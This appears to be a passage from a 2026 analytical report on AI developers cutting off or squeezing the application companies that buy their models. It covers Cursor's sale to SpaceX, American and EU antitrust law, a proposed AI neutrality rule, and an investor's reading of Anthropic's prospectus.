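A developer can't take back an open-weight model that an application company has already downloaded. The company has to rent or buy chips to run it, or pay a hosting firm, but it can choose among many hosts. In March 2026 Brookings judged that GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was similar to American models at coding and dramatically cheaper.

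The maker of an open-weight model can still stop publishing new versions or attach conditions to them. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) note in *AI Neutrality*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that Meta's Llama models require some large users to sign licences, whose terms could differ between customers. A more immediate problem is that few corporate customers use Chinese models, so an application company that relied on one might lose their business.

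An application company that trains its own model no longer has to rely on a supplier's, but training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on how much the company uses the model before it goes out of date. Suppose training costs $200 million, and running the model costs $15 million a month, compared with $40 million for the same work through an API. The company saves $25 million a month and recovers the training cost in eight months. If it has to replace the model after six months, it loses $50 million. A company with twice as much work would save $300 million in those six months and gain $100 million overall, so this defence suits only the largest application companies.

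Training its own model can also lead a supplier to cut an application company off, the very risk the model was meant to guard against, because developers are most reluctant to supply companies that train competing models. The company should therefore keep clear records of where its training data came from and have another supplier ready before it announces its model.

### Notice periods

A contract can give an application company time to find another supplier. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice, which was probably enough to adapt its harness to another model, but Windsurf had less than one week.

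A notice period protects only what the contract covers. Without Astra, Cursor would have fallen behind before its notice ran out. An application company would do better to negotiate a right to each new model on the day the developer releases it to other customers. It should also try to keep out any clause that lets the developer cancel when the company changes owners, like the one in OpenAI's contract with Cursor.

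Developers will want something in return, such as a minimum spending commitment, which makes it harder for the company to move its business when another developer releases a better model. A startup may be too small a customer to get protective terms at all.

### Cursor's growth and sale

Cursor tried most of these defences. By early 2026, about 60% of its $2 billion in annualized revenue came from corporate customers, which gave it some protection as individual programmers left for Claude Code's cheaper subscriptions.

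Cursor also reduced its purchases by training its own models, called Composer. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, by taking Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and training it further on coding. This was much cheaper than training a model from scratch, but Cursor still had far less computing power than the developers it competed with. SpaceX had plenty of computing power, and the two companies released Grok 4.5 together in July.

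By then SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, about thirty times Cursor's run-rate revenue at the start of the year. The purchase closed in August. According to Popular AI, Cursor said the deal would give it access to SpaceX's computing infrastructure to build stronger models. IDC said in September that the next version, Grok 4.6, had won a meaningful following among Cursor's users, and that it thought the industry was underestimating the model.

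The price suggests that Cursor was in a strong position. SpaceX already had a model and a coding tool, so it was paying mainly for things it lacked, such as Cursor's customers, harness and knowledge of how programmers work. Just after OpenAI announced the cut-off, Anthropic offered more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which also shows that Cursor was a valuable customer.

Cursor's costs suggest that it depended on its suppliers. It was selling below cost, and some of its spending went to companies whose own products were taking its users. It could have raised more money and continued alone, but it would still have needed either much lower prices from its suppliers or a model good enough to replace theirs. The evidence fits a company with enough customers to command a high price but no clear way to profit while it relied on its suppliers' models.

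The sale gave Cursor a secure supply of one model but put its access to OpenAI's models at risk. Few other application companies can protect themselves by selling to a developer, because few developers are as rich as SpaceX and also have a weak product in the application company's market.

Cursor now has its own conflict of interest. In May, before the sale, Ramzanali and Wheeler predicted that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business would have an incentive to favour each other. Cursor's current prices fit that prediction, since its flat fee covers Grok and customers pay separately for Claude and GPT.

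### Legal software

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has tried a different defence. OpenAI's startup fund is one of its investors, and Harvey uses other developers' models as well as OpenAI's. Ramzanali and Rajan see the investment mainly as a danger to Harvey's competitors, because it gives OpenAI a reason to serve Harvey better and no law stops OpenAI from doing so.

A supplier's investment may not protect Harvey for long either. In October 2023 the same fund led an $8 million investment in Cursor's maker, and less than three years later OpenAI tried to cut Cursor off. OpenAI has also begun to offer its own agents for legal work. If those agents became a large business, OpenAI could easily earn more from them than from its stake in Harvey.

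Thomson Reuters has a stronger defence in Westlaw, its database of court decisions with notes by its own editors. If Anthropic stopped supplying Thomson Reuters, the company could search Westlaw with another developer's model. A law firm that switched to Claude Cowork might still need a Westlaw subscription to check its citations. Such a database takes decades to build, so another application company couldn't quickly create its own. Westlaw protects Thomson Reuters less in tasks that don't need the database, such as summarising a contract the client has supplied.

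Cursor has valuable data too, but much of it shows how people use a coding tool, and Anthropic and OpenAI can collect similar data from Claude Code and Codex. Westlaw's editorial notes would be harder to reproduce from usage data.

### Refusal to sell under American law

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The rival's share of skiers fell by about half. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the rival because the larger company had given up sales in the short run and couldn't offer a good business reason for doing so.

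The court has since kept this exception narrow. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the phone company Verizon was accused of giving competitors poor access to its network, which a telecommunications law required it to share. The court found no antitrust violation, partly because Verizon had never voluntarily sold this access and so had not given up a profitable business. It placed the Aspen decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and warned that forced sharing could discourage companies from building networks.

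A federal appeals court applied these precedents to software in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013). Microsoft had withdrawn some Windows 95 programming interfaces that Novell wanted for its word processor, WordPerfect, which competed with Microsoft Word. Novell lost because it hadn't shown that Microsoft gave up profits in the short run.

Windsurf would have had a better argument than Verizon's competitors, because Anthropic had chosen to sell to it and then stopped at short notice, even though Windsurf was willing to pay. But Anthropic could have replied that it was short of computing power and preferred customers who would stay.

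Oddly, the focus on lost profits also makes a refusal to supply harder to challenge when it takes more customers from the rival. In the earlier example with 100 users, a developer that withholds its model at a diversion ratio of 30% earns $500 a month less, which looks like the sacrifice in Aspen. At 60%, it earns $1,000 more from the start, so it sacrifices no profit.

Before a court considered these questions, the application company would have to prove that the developer had monopoly power in a defined market, or was dangerously close to getting it. American courts seldom find monopoly power when a company has less than half of the market's sales. No developer is above that level in Menlo Ventures' figures, but OpenAI is above it in a16z's, so the result might depend on which survey the court accepted.

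The application company would probably argue for a narrower market, such as models good enough to run a coding agent. It would then have to show that customers wouldn't switch in large numbers if one developer raised its price by, say, 10%. Brookings' judgement that application companies can switch models would count against it, and so would its own product if it already offered models from all three developers. A company that depended on a single model would have better evidence, but might run out of money before the trial.

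The three developers' combined market share would not solve this problem, because if they all refused to sell, the application company would have to prove that they had agreed to refuse. Similar terms of service and similar behaviour are not enough by themselves to prove an agreement.

### Margin squeezes and recent American cases

American law makes a margin squeeze hard to challenge. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers that rented AT&T's lines complained that it charged them too much while selling its own internet service too cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that a company with no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals can set its wholesale price as it likes. Its low retail price is illegal only if it is below cost and the company is likely to recover the losses by charging more later.

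In the earlier margin-squeeze example, the developer sold its subscription for $20, above its own cost of $12, so the squeeze would be lawful in the United States.

The American disputes of 2026 did not test these rules on the sale of models. Elon Musk's xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's exclusive place in the iPhone's software. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* noted that xAI would have to show its losses came from reduced competition rather than ordinary rivalry. The case was still going in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight*, 2026). It concerns access to iPhone users, so even a victory for xAI would do little to settle whether OpenAI must sell its models to a rival.

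The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, not the treatment of competing application companies.

### Dominance and margin squeezes in the European Union

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. EU courts presume that a company with half the market is dominant, and they upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant when it had just under 40% and its competitors were much smaller. By Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic has a similar share, but its competitors are much closer to it in size, so it isn't clearly dominant.

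An application company would have a much better chance in the European Union than in the United States if the developer were dominant. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's highest court considered a Swedish phone company that sold broadband access to competitors and broadband service to the public. It ruled that a margin squeeze can be an abuse even if the company has no separate duty to supply its competitors. The usual test is whether the company's own product would be profitable if it had to pay the wholesale price it charges competitors. The squeeze must also be capable of harming competition, and the company may defend it by showing that consumers gain enough to make up for the harm.

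Our $20 subscription would fail this test, and Anthropic's real plans probably would too, but a European court would have to decide which subscribers and features to count. The court might accept that a flat price encourages people to use more tokens without costing the developer much more.

EU law on refusals to supply has also moved in favour of application companies. Courts used to require proof that a company couldn't do business without the input it was refused. In a 2025 ruling about Google's Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen, the EU's highest court dropped that requirement for platforms that a dominant company had built for others to use. A model API is also a platform built for others to use.

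### The WhatsApp order

The nearest European case in 2026 concerned access to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, leaving only Meta AI. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that Meta restored access in March 2026 after the European Commission intervened. But Meta could now charge a fee, and Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued in a speech that it was too high for rivals to sustain (European Commission, 2026).

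In June the European Commission (2026) ordered Meta to restore the assistants' access while the Commission finished its investigation. It had used this emergency power only once before since gaining it in 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reported the Commission's preliminary view that Meta had been dominant since at least January 2023 and had closed infrastructure it had developed for outside companies and previously opened to them.

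An application company could use much of this reasoning against a developer that closed its API or charged a prohibitive price for it. Dominance would be harder to prove, because a coding program can replace Claude with GPT, while an assistant has no other way to reach WhatsApp's users inside WhatsApp. The order also came about five months after the ban took effect, which would have been much too late for Windsurf.

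### The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to work faster by setting rules in advance for very large companies, known as gatekeepers, and restricting how they favour their own products. But it applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines and operating systems. ICLE, an American think tank often sceptical of such regulation, points out that a standalone AI service, however large, falls outside the law unless it fits one of those types.

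Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May that the Commission had decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission did make AI and cloud computing enforcement priorities. It was also investigating whether to bring some of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Act, which might help companies that buy models through those clouds but wouldn't help a company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

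The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch providers. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers must remove obstacles to switching and to using several providers at once. From January 12, 2027, they may not charge for the switch itself, though they may still charge a customer for ending a contract early, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*.

The EU Data Act's switching rules would not have helped Cursor. As Constantin pointed out in August, they protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. They also cover only customers in the EU, and Cursor is an American company. A model API may not count as a covered service either. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* describes a grey zone in which companies must examine each service separately.

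The Data Act might work against an application company. If Cursor's online service is covered, Cursor has to help its European customers move to a competitor such as Claude Code. The rules took effect in September 2025, but enforcement may be slow. Taylor Wessing saw no immediate sign that national regulators were preparing to enforce them.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law that would stop developers from discriminating among their customers. Developers could still make applications, but they would have to treat "similarly situated" customers alike, and their own products and the companies they had invested in would count as customers. The rule resembles net neutrality, under which an internet provider may not slow down one video service to help another. Its main clause borrows from a 1934 American telephone law.

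Their draft covers prices, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new model versions. It would also ban fees for switching models or using several at once, and would forbid developers from using an application's private business information to compete with it. Developers would have to publish their prices and their reasons for refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service if they offered it on fair terms.

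Brookings supported the idea in March 2026. It accepted that a refusal to sell might not work while application companies could switch models, but didn't want to rely on their always being able to. Ramzanali and Rajan add that if one developer has the best model for even six months and uses that time to win an application market, it may keep its customers after other models catch up.

The table applies the draft to conduct described earlier. Only the first result is Ramzanali and Rajan's own.

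| Conduct | Probable result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts off Windsurf | Forbidden |
| OpenAI puts a coding model in Codex a week before the API | Probably forbidden, because the rule covers new versions |
| A developer gives its own product scarce computing power first | Forbidden |
| A developer uses a rival's private sales data to plan a competing product | Forbidden, but difficult to detect |
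| OpenAI withholds Astra from Cursor | Unclear, because OpenAI distrusted Cursor's owner |
| Anthropic sells Claude Code subscriptions far below API prices | Unclear |

### Objections to the rule

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) opposes regulating the industry before anyone has shown that it causes harm. He argues that partnerships between large technology platforms and AI developers most likely divide the work efficiently, with the platforms supplying money and computing power. His argument is mainly about those partnerships, and it applies less easily to a developer that cuts off a competing application. But some of his caution seems justified there too, since none of the four known cut-offs involved an independent application company with no link to a competing model.

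The draft addresses security better than any other objection. Under it, developers could refuse customers controlled by foreign adversaries and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. A developer with a dangerous model could also require the same identity checks of every customer. A customer that has done nothing wrong but that the developer doesn't trust is a harder case. OpenAI's concern about SpaceX was based on how Musk's other companies had behaved, and the draft doesn't specify whether that would be enough to justify refusing a customer.

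The draft has no explicit exception for distillation. A developer could argue that a customer whose owner trains a competing model is in a different situation from an independent one. If a court agreed, the rule would permit most of the cut-offs that have happened. Yet Ramzanali and Rajan think the rule would have protected Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy the company, so they evidently don't consider ownership a good enough reason to cut off a customer.

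A better rule would let developers forbid all customers from training models on their outputs (distillation), check for violations and cut off violators. A change of owner could justify stricter checks but not an immediate refusal. OpenAI and SpaceX's December agreement took roughly this form, though its protections are not public and nobody yet knows whether they work. But distillation is hard to detect from the outside, so a developer that had to wait for proof might act too late.

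When computing power is short, a developer can serve its own subscribers before its rivals' users. Suppose it has 900 units of computing power, its subscribers want 800 and rivals' users want 400. If it serves its subscribers first, rivals get 100 units. If it has to cut everyone by the same proportion, its subscribers get 600 and rivals get 300. At the earlier margins of $10 per unit from subscribers and $4 from rivals, the equal cut reduces its profit from $8,400 to $7,200. Developers would have slightly less reason to build data centres if they had to share capacity this way, but application companies would have more reason to rely on an API, which could increase demand for it.

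Deciding which customers are similar may be the hardest part. One company might buy 50 billion tokens a month at a steady rate, while another buys 10 billion, mostly during working hours when the chips are busy. The first costs less to serve per token and should probably pay less per token. The developer's own product is even harder to compare, because the developer doesn't need a contract or a salesperson to supply it and can use it to help plan the next model. A regulator would need a definition loose enough to allow sensible discounts but strict enough to stop a developer from finding some difference to justify almost anything.

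Equal prices may also achieve less than they seem to. If Anthropic had to charge Claude Code the API price, Claude Code would appear to lose money and the API division would gain the same amount. Anthropic's total profit wouldn't change, and it could keep selling the subscription at $100. To stop a margin squeeze, the law would have to require the subscription price to cover the API price of the tokens subscribers use, as the TeliaSonera test does. Anthropic would then have to raise the price of Claude Code, tighten its limits or cut its API prices, and the first two would leave subscribers worse off.

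The draft's ban on bundles also needs revision. It would stop a developer from selling access to a model together with a product that isn't needed to provide that access. Read literally, this could ban an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription that includes a coding agent. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about dominant gatekeepers, but their definition of a provider has no minimum size, so a startup with one small model would face the same rules as OpenAI.

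Congress could fix these problems, but Brookings considered new legislation unlikely in the current political climate. The FTC could try to write the rule under its existing powers, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect that to lead to a legal challenge. They have little faith in developers' voluntary promises. States may have more freedom to act. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block it.

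## How does the strategy look to an investor?

Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares. It added third-quarter results on November 2 and listed its shares on November 19. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, but many of its customers could leave at short notice, and it had promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

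### What investors ask about revenue

Investors value a dollar of revenue more if it is profitable and likely to continue and grow. They also value it more if it comes from many customers the company deals with directly. API sales to a rival differ from sales of a developer's own product on all of these points.

| | API sales to a rival | Sales of the developer's own product |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Follows the rival's sales; the developer spends little to find users | The developer has to find the users |
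| Margin | Earned on the tokens only | Earned on the tokens and the application, less the cost of heavy users on flat plans |
| Retention | The rival can send its requests to another model | Users have to change their tools and habits |
| Concentration | A few large accounts | Mostly many small ones |
| Control of the customer | The rival has the account and sees how people use the software | The developer has both |

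The developer's own product looks better on most of these points, but selling to a rival that has a million users can bring in a lot of revenue right away.

Investors often measure retention by comparing what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then. Anthropic's figure was about 900%, according to Sacra, so those customers together were spending about nine times as much. The figure can be this high even if many customers leave. For example, if ten customers spent $1 million each last year, and two have left while the other eight now spend $11.25 million each, the figure is 900%.

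Anthropic has already lost business by competing with a customer. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook alone makes little difference to a company of Anthropic's size, but an investor would want to know how many other customers are preparing to move their spending.

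Before the filing, Morningstar also asked in *How Anthropic makes money* how much future use customers had contracted for. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue. Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of Fireblocks, explained the reluctance to commit in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), saying "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because another company could jump ahead with its next model.

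### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). The table combines the 2026 figures that Rijo and Sacra took from the prospectus and its amendment. Figures marked "about" are calculated from those.

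| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about 132% | about $3.4 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | about $5.6 billion | profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's growth of 47% in three months was a third of the previous quarter's rate, though it would be extraordinary for almost any other company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. The company also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

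Without those charges and employees' pay in shares, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Leaving out pay in shares, which came to $2.2 billion in the first half of the year, can mislead investors. Such pay costs Anthropic no cash, but it gives employees part of the company and leaves a smaller part for everyone else.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter is less alarming than it looks. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

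Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, would be the most useful figure for judging API sales. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which the marketplace for private-company shares wrote before the filing, called it the number that most divides optimists from pessimists about AI developers. Press accounts of the prospectus disagree on it. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on computing for research, but Sacra's figures imply that all its computing and infrastructure cost only about $8.9 billion. The gross margin was about 85% if serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 45% if it accounted for all $8.9 billion.

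Anthropic has committed far more money to its suppliers than its customers have committed to it. By November it had agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing power and leases, about half of it after 2030. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 30, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it is in no immediate danger. But it has to pay for much of the computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which makes it harder to turn away a large customer, even one that competes with Claude Code.

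The reported figures break down revenue by how customers pay, so they don't show how much comes from competitors. In the first nine months of 2026, metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, and subscriptions $6.9 billion, or 21%. Metered use includes both Cursor's purchases and large businesses' use of Claude Code, so the split might hardly change even if Anthropic's own products were replacing its sales to rivals.

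### Sales through cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and they are also its investors, suppliers of computing power and competitors, as Fried points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). When they sell Anthropic's models, they can earn money from the same customer twice, by taking a fee on the sale and by charging Anthropic for computing power.

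A company can report sales made through a cloud provider in two ways. Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, the cloud company keeps $20, and the computing power costs Anthropic $40. If Anthropic reports the sale gross, it records $100 of revenue and counts the $20 fee as an expense. If it reports the sale net, it records only the $80 it receives. It makes $40 either way, but the margin is 40% on gross revenue and 50% on net revenue. Under accounting rules, the method depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer gets it.

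The choice between gross and net reporting can noticeably change how large a company appears. If Anthropic reports gross and the cloud companies keep 20% (an invented figure), its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion would have been about $14.7 billion under net reporting. Investors comparing two developers' revenue therefore need to know whether both use the same method.

The figures on large customers suggest that Anthropic reports its revenue gross. If three cloud companies handle nearly half of that revenue, at least one of them must handle about 16% or more. Yet Sacra reports that no single customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic therefore seems to count the businesses that use Claude as its customers, rather than the cloud companies that bill them. Companies that do this usually report gross, though that doesn't prove Anthropic does.

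Cloud companies have a strong interest in keeping Claude on sale. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June, according to Bishop's *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?* (2026). If Amazon dropped Claude to promote its own models, it would damage one of its most valuable investments. Anthropic and the application companies that compete with it, such as Cursor, have no comparable stakes in each other to discourage either side from ending the relationship.

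### How much Anthropic depends on a few customers

Two customers reportedly provided about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's run rate in mid-2025. Investors had only guessed that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), but the guess is reasonable because both companies sold a lot of Claude to programmers. QbitAI also reports that, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

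| Period | Customers counted | Share of revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, run rate | Two largest | 30% | $1.2 billion a year |
| All of 2025 | Two largest | 24% | $1.1 billion |
| January–September 2026 | Five largest | 25% | $8.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Five largest | 21% | $3.6 billion |

These figures are consistent because the first covers only a few weeks, while the second covers a year in which many other customers arrived. By 2026, the five largest customers together provided the share of revenue that two had provided the year before. If the same five were the largest throughout, they provided about 29% of revenue in the first half of the year and 21% in the third quarter.

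The share of Anthropic's revenue that came from its largest customers fell, but the amount at risk grew. In 2025, it could have lost $1.1 billion if its two largest customers had left. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its five largest customers paid it more than three times that much.

An October 2026 press report that SpaceX and Microsoft together provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months, each of the two would have had to provide almost exactly 10%, and the other three of the top five would have shared only 5%. The report may describe an earlier period or may include Microsoft's sales of Claude to its cloud customers.

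Cursor alone is unlikely to have provided 10% of Anthropic's revenue. It had close to $4 billion in annualised revenue, or about $1 billion a quarter, when SpaceX bought it, according to The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*. Even if Cursor had spent all of that on Claude, it would have provided about 6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's revenue looks far more concentrated by another measure. According to Ramp's data, the top 1% of customers provide 80% of enterprise revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian called this a level of risk "unseen in any other software category we track." But if 300,000 businesses paid for Claude, the top 1% would be 3,000 companies, and Anthropic could lose any one of them without much trouble. The danger is that they all cut back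 for the same reason, such as a better model from Google or a general effort to spend less on AI.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this revenue comes from distillation. If they are right, better enforcement against distillation would cost Anthropic substantial revenue.

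### What losing rival customers would cost

In this invented example, a developer sells $12 billion of tokens a year to rival application companies at a gross margin of 50%. If all of them leave, it loses $6 billion of gross profit a year. Some of the rivals' users move to the developer's own products, which recovers 40% of the lost revenue, or $4.8 billion. At a gross margin of 60%, that revenue adds $2.88 billion of gross profit, so the developer is $3.12 billion a year worse off.

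The developer earns a higher margin on its own products, but it would still have to recover 83 cents of every dollar of lost revenue to break even. This is the diversion test applied to revenue instead of users.

How much the developer recovers depends on why the rivals left. If the developer cut them off, many of their users might follow the model to the developer's own product. If the rivals left because another developer had a better model, few users would want a product that runs on the worse one. If it recovered only 10 cents per dollar, the developer would get back $720 million of gross profit and still lose $5.28 billion.

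Long contracts for computing power make the loss worse. Suppose the developer must still pay the full $6 billion for the capacity it used to serve the rivals. It can serve the users it won back on some of the idle chips at no extra computing cost, but its profit still falls by $7.2 billion, the full difference between the revenue it lost and the revenue it recovered. The loss shrinks only if the developer finds other customers for the capacity.

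During a shortage of computing power, Anthropic could quickly find other customers to replace a large one that left. It bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter because it didn't have enough of its own. If a large customer had left then, Anthropic could have bought less of this capacity and lost much less profit. Losing the same customer in 2029, after many new data centres have opened, could cost Anthropic far more.

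### Anthropic and SpaceX

SpaceX is a supplier, customer and competitor of Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from one customer, which its filing called "Customer B." Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026). Anthropic had overtaken the US government, for years SpaceX's main source of income.

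Under the current contracts, monthly payments rise from the $1.25 billion agreed in May to about $3.1 billion starting in December, and could total $120.5 billion by the end of 2029.

That total is far from guaranteed, because either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August, under the June terms, to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. By the end of May 2027, SpaceX could therefore lose a large part of its revenue, and Anthropic could lose a large part of its computing power.

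Cursor's purchases of Claude are small compared with these payments. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, about nine times Cursor's entire quarterly revenue at the time of the sale. If Anthropic cut Cursor off to help Claude Code, it would risk its computing supply for a modest gain in coding, which supports IDC's explanation of Anthropic's August offer to Cursor. SpaceX also has reason to be careful, because no other customer pays it nearly as much for computing; Google, for example, pays about $920 million a month.

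Each company also has reasons to depend less on the other. Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure, partly to replace expensive short-term capacity. Elon Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the agreement to be short, and SpaceX may want the chips for Grok. An investor who owns shares in both companies is less diversified than they might seem, because a fall in demand for Claude would reduce Anthropic's sales and SpaceX could then lose its largest customer.

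### Where the profit might end up

Investors disagree about which part of the business will make money in the long run. Some expect models to become a commodity and applications to earn the profit. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) adds that Anthropic's largest costs are payments to firms with the money and motive to copy its product, which makes its profits hard to defend. Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* argues that Anthropic's high valuation depends on expensive tokens, which encourage customers to use fewer of them or find a cheaper model.

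The evidence for this is limited so far. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, but customers' extra use added many times that amount. An investor who expects prices to keep falling should still value Claude Code more highly than sales to Cursor, because an application might keep its margin when token prices fall.

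Others think that a developer with a better model can charge more for it and keep the profit. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, predicted that Anthropic could become the first company worth $6 trillion, citing its pricing power and margins. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its financial model of AI companies to investors. The profit forecast in their title was correct for adjusted operating profit, which was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic had an unadjusted operating loss of $567 million.

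Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude as a sign of pricing power. That number doubled to over 1,000 between February and April, and by October it was nearly 2,000. But large customers are in the best position to negotiate discounts and to use several developers' models at once. A customer that spends heavily on Claude finds it useful now but may still be able to leave.

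The third quarter suggests that a lead in models is valuable but doesn't last long. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives several likely causes for the slowdown: users disliked some of Anthropic's Opus models, its Fable models came with unpopular rules on data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers respond this quickly to a weak release, a developer has to stay ahead to keep its prices up. Selling to rivals adds to this risk, because their software often makes it easy to switch models.

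Another argument is that consumer reach lasts longer than a lead in models. OpenAI can lose its lead for six months and still have more than a billion people using ChatGPT. It can also earn money from people who never subscribe by showing them advertisements, which it has begun testing in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. If advertising brought in a hypothetical $10 a year from each of a billion users, OpenAI would earn $10 billion a year, and it would not lose that revenue if an application company switched to another model.

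Finally, some investors see a developer's shares mainly as an option on far more capable AI. An option costs a limited amount and pays off very well if an unlikely event happens. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if this plan fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan makes Anthropic worth $15 trillion and a 90% chance that Anthropic ends up worth $500 billion. Its expected value is then $1.95 trillion, about four times what it would most likely be worth. On this view, sales to Cursor matter mostly because they help pay for research.

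The comparison with an option is imperfect. The buyer of an option can let it expire if the event doesn't happen, but Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power either way. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, but in a bad year the company might have to issue many new shares or borrow heavily to keep going.

Shareholders also can't be sure of receiving the gains if the plan succeeds. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. Its founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust generally elects most of the directors. Anthropic could therefore give up profitable sales for safety, and public shareholders would have little power to stop it.

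### OpenAI, and the market's verdict

OpenAI would probably lose a smaller share of its revenue than Anthropic if competitors stopped buying its models. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in the spring of 2026, and InterCapital, an investment firm, said OpenAI's mix was the reverse, with most revenue coming from consumers. That exaggerates the contrast, since businesses already provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue. Still, The AI Corner reported that Cursor was on track to pay OpenAI just over $1 billion in 2026, about 3% of the $30 billion OpenAI expected to take in.

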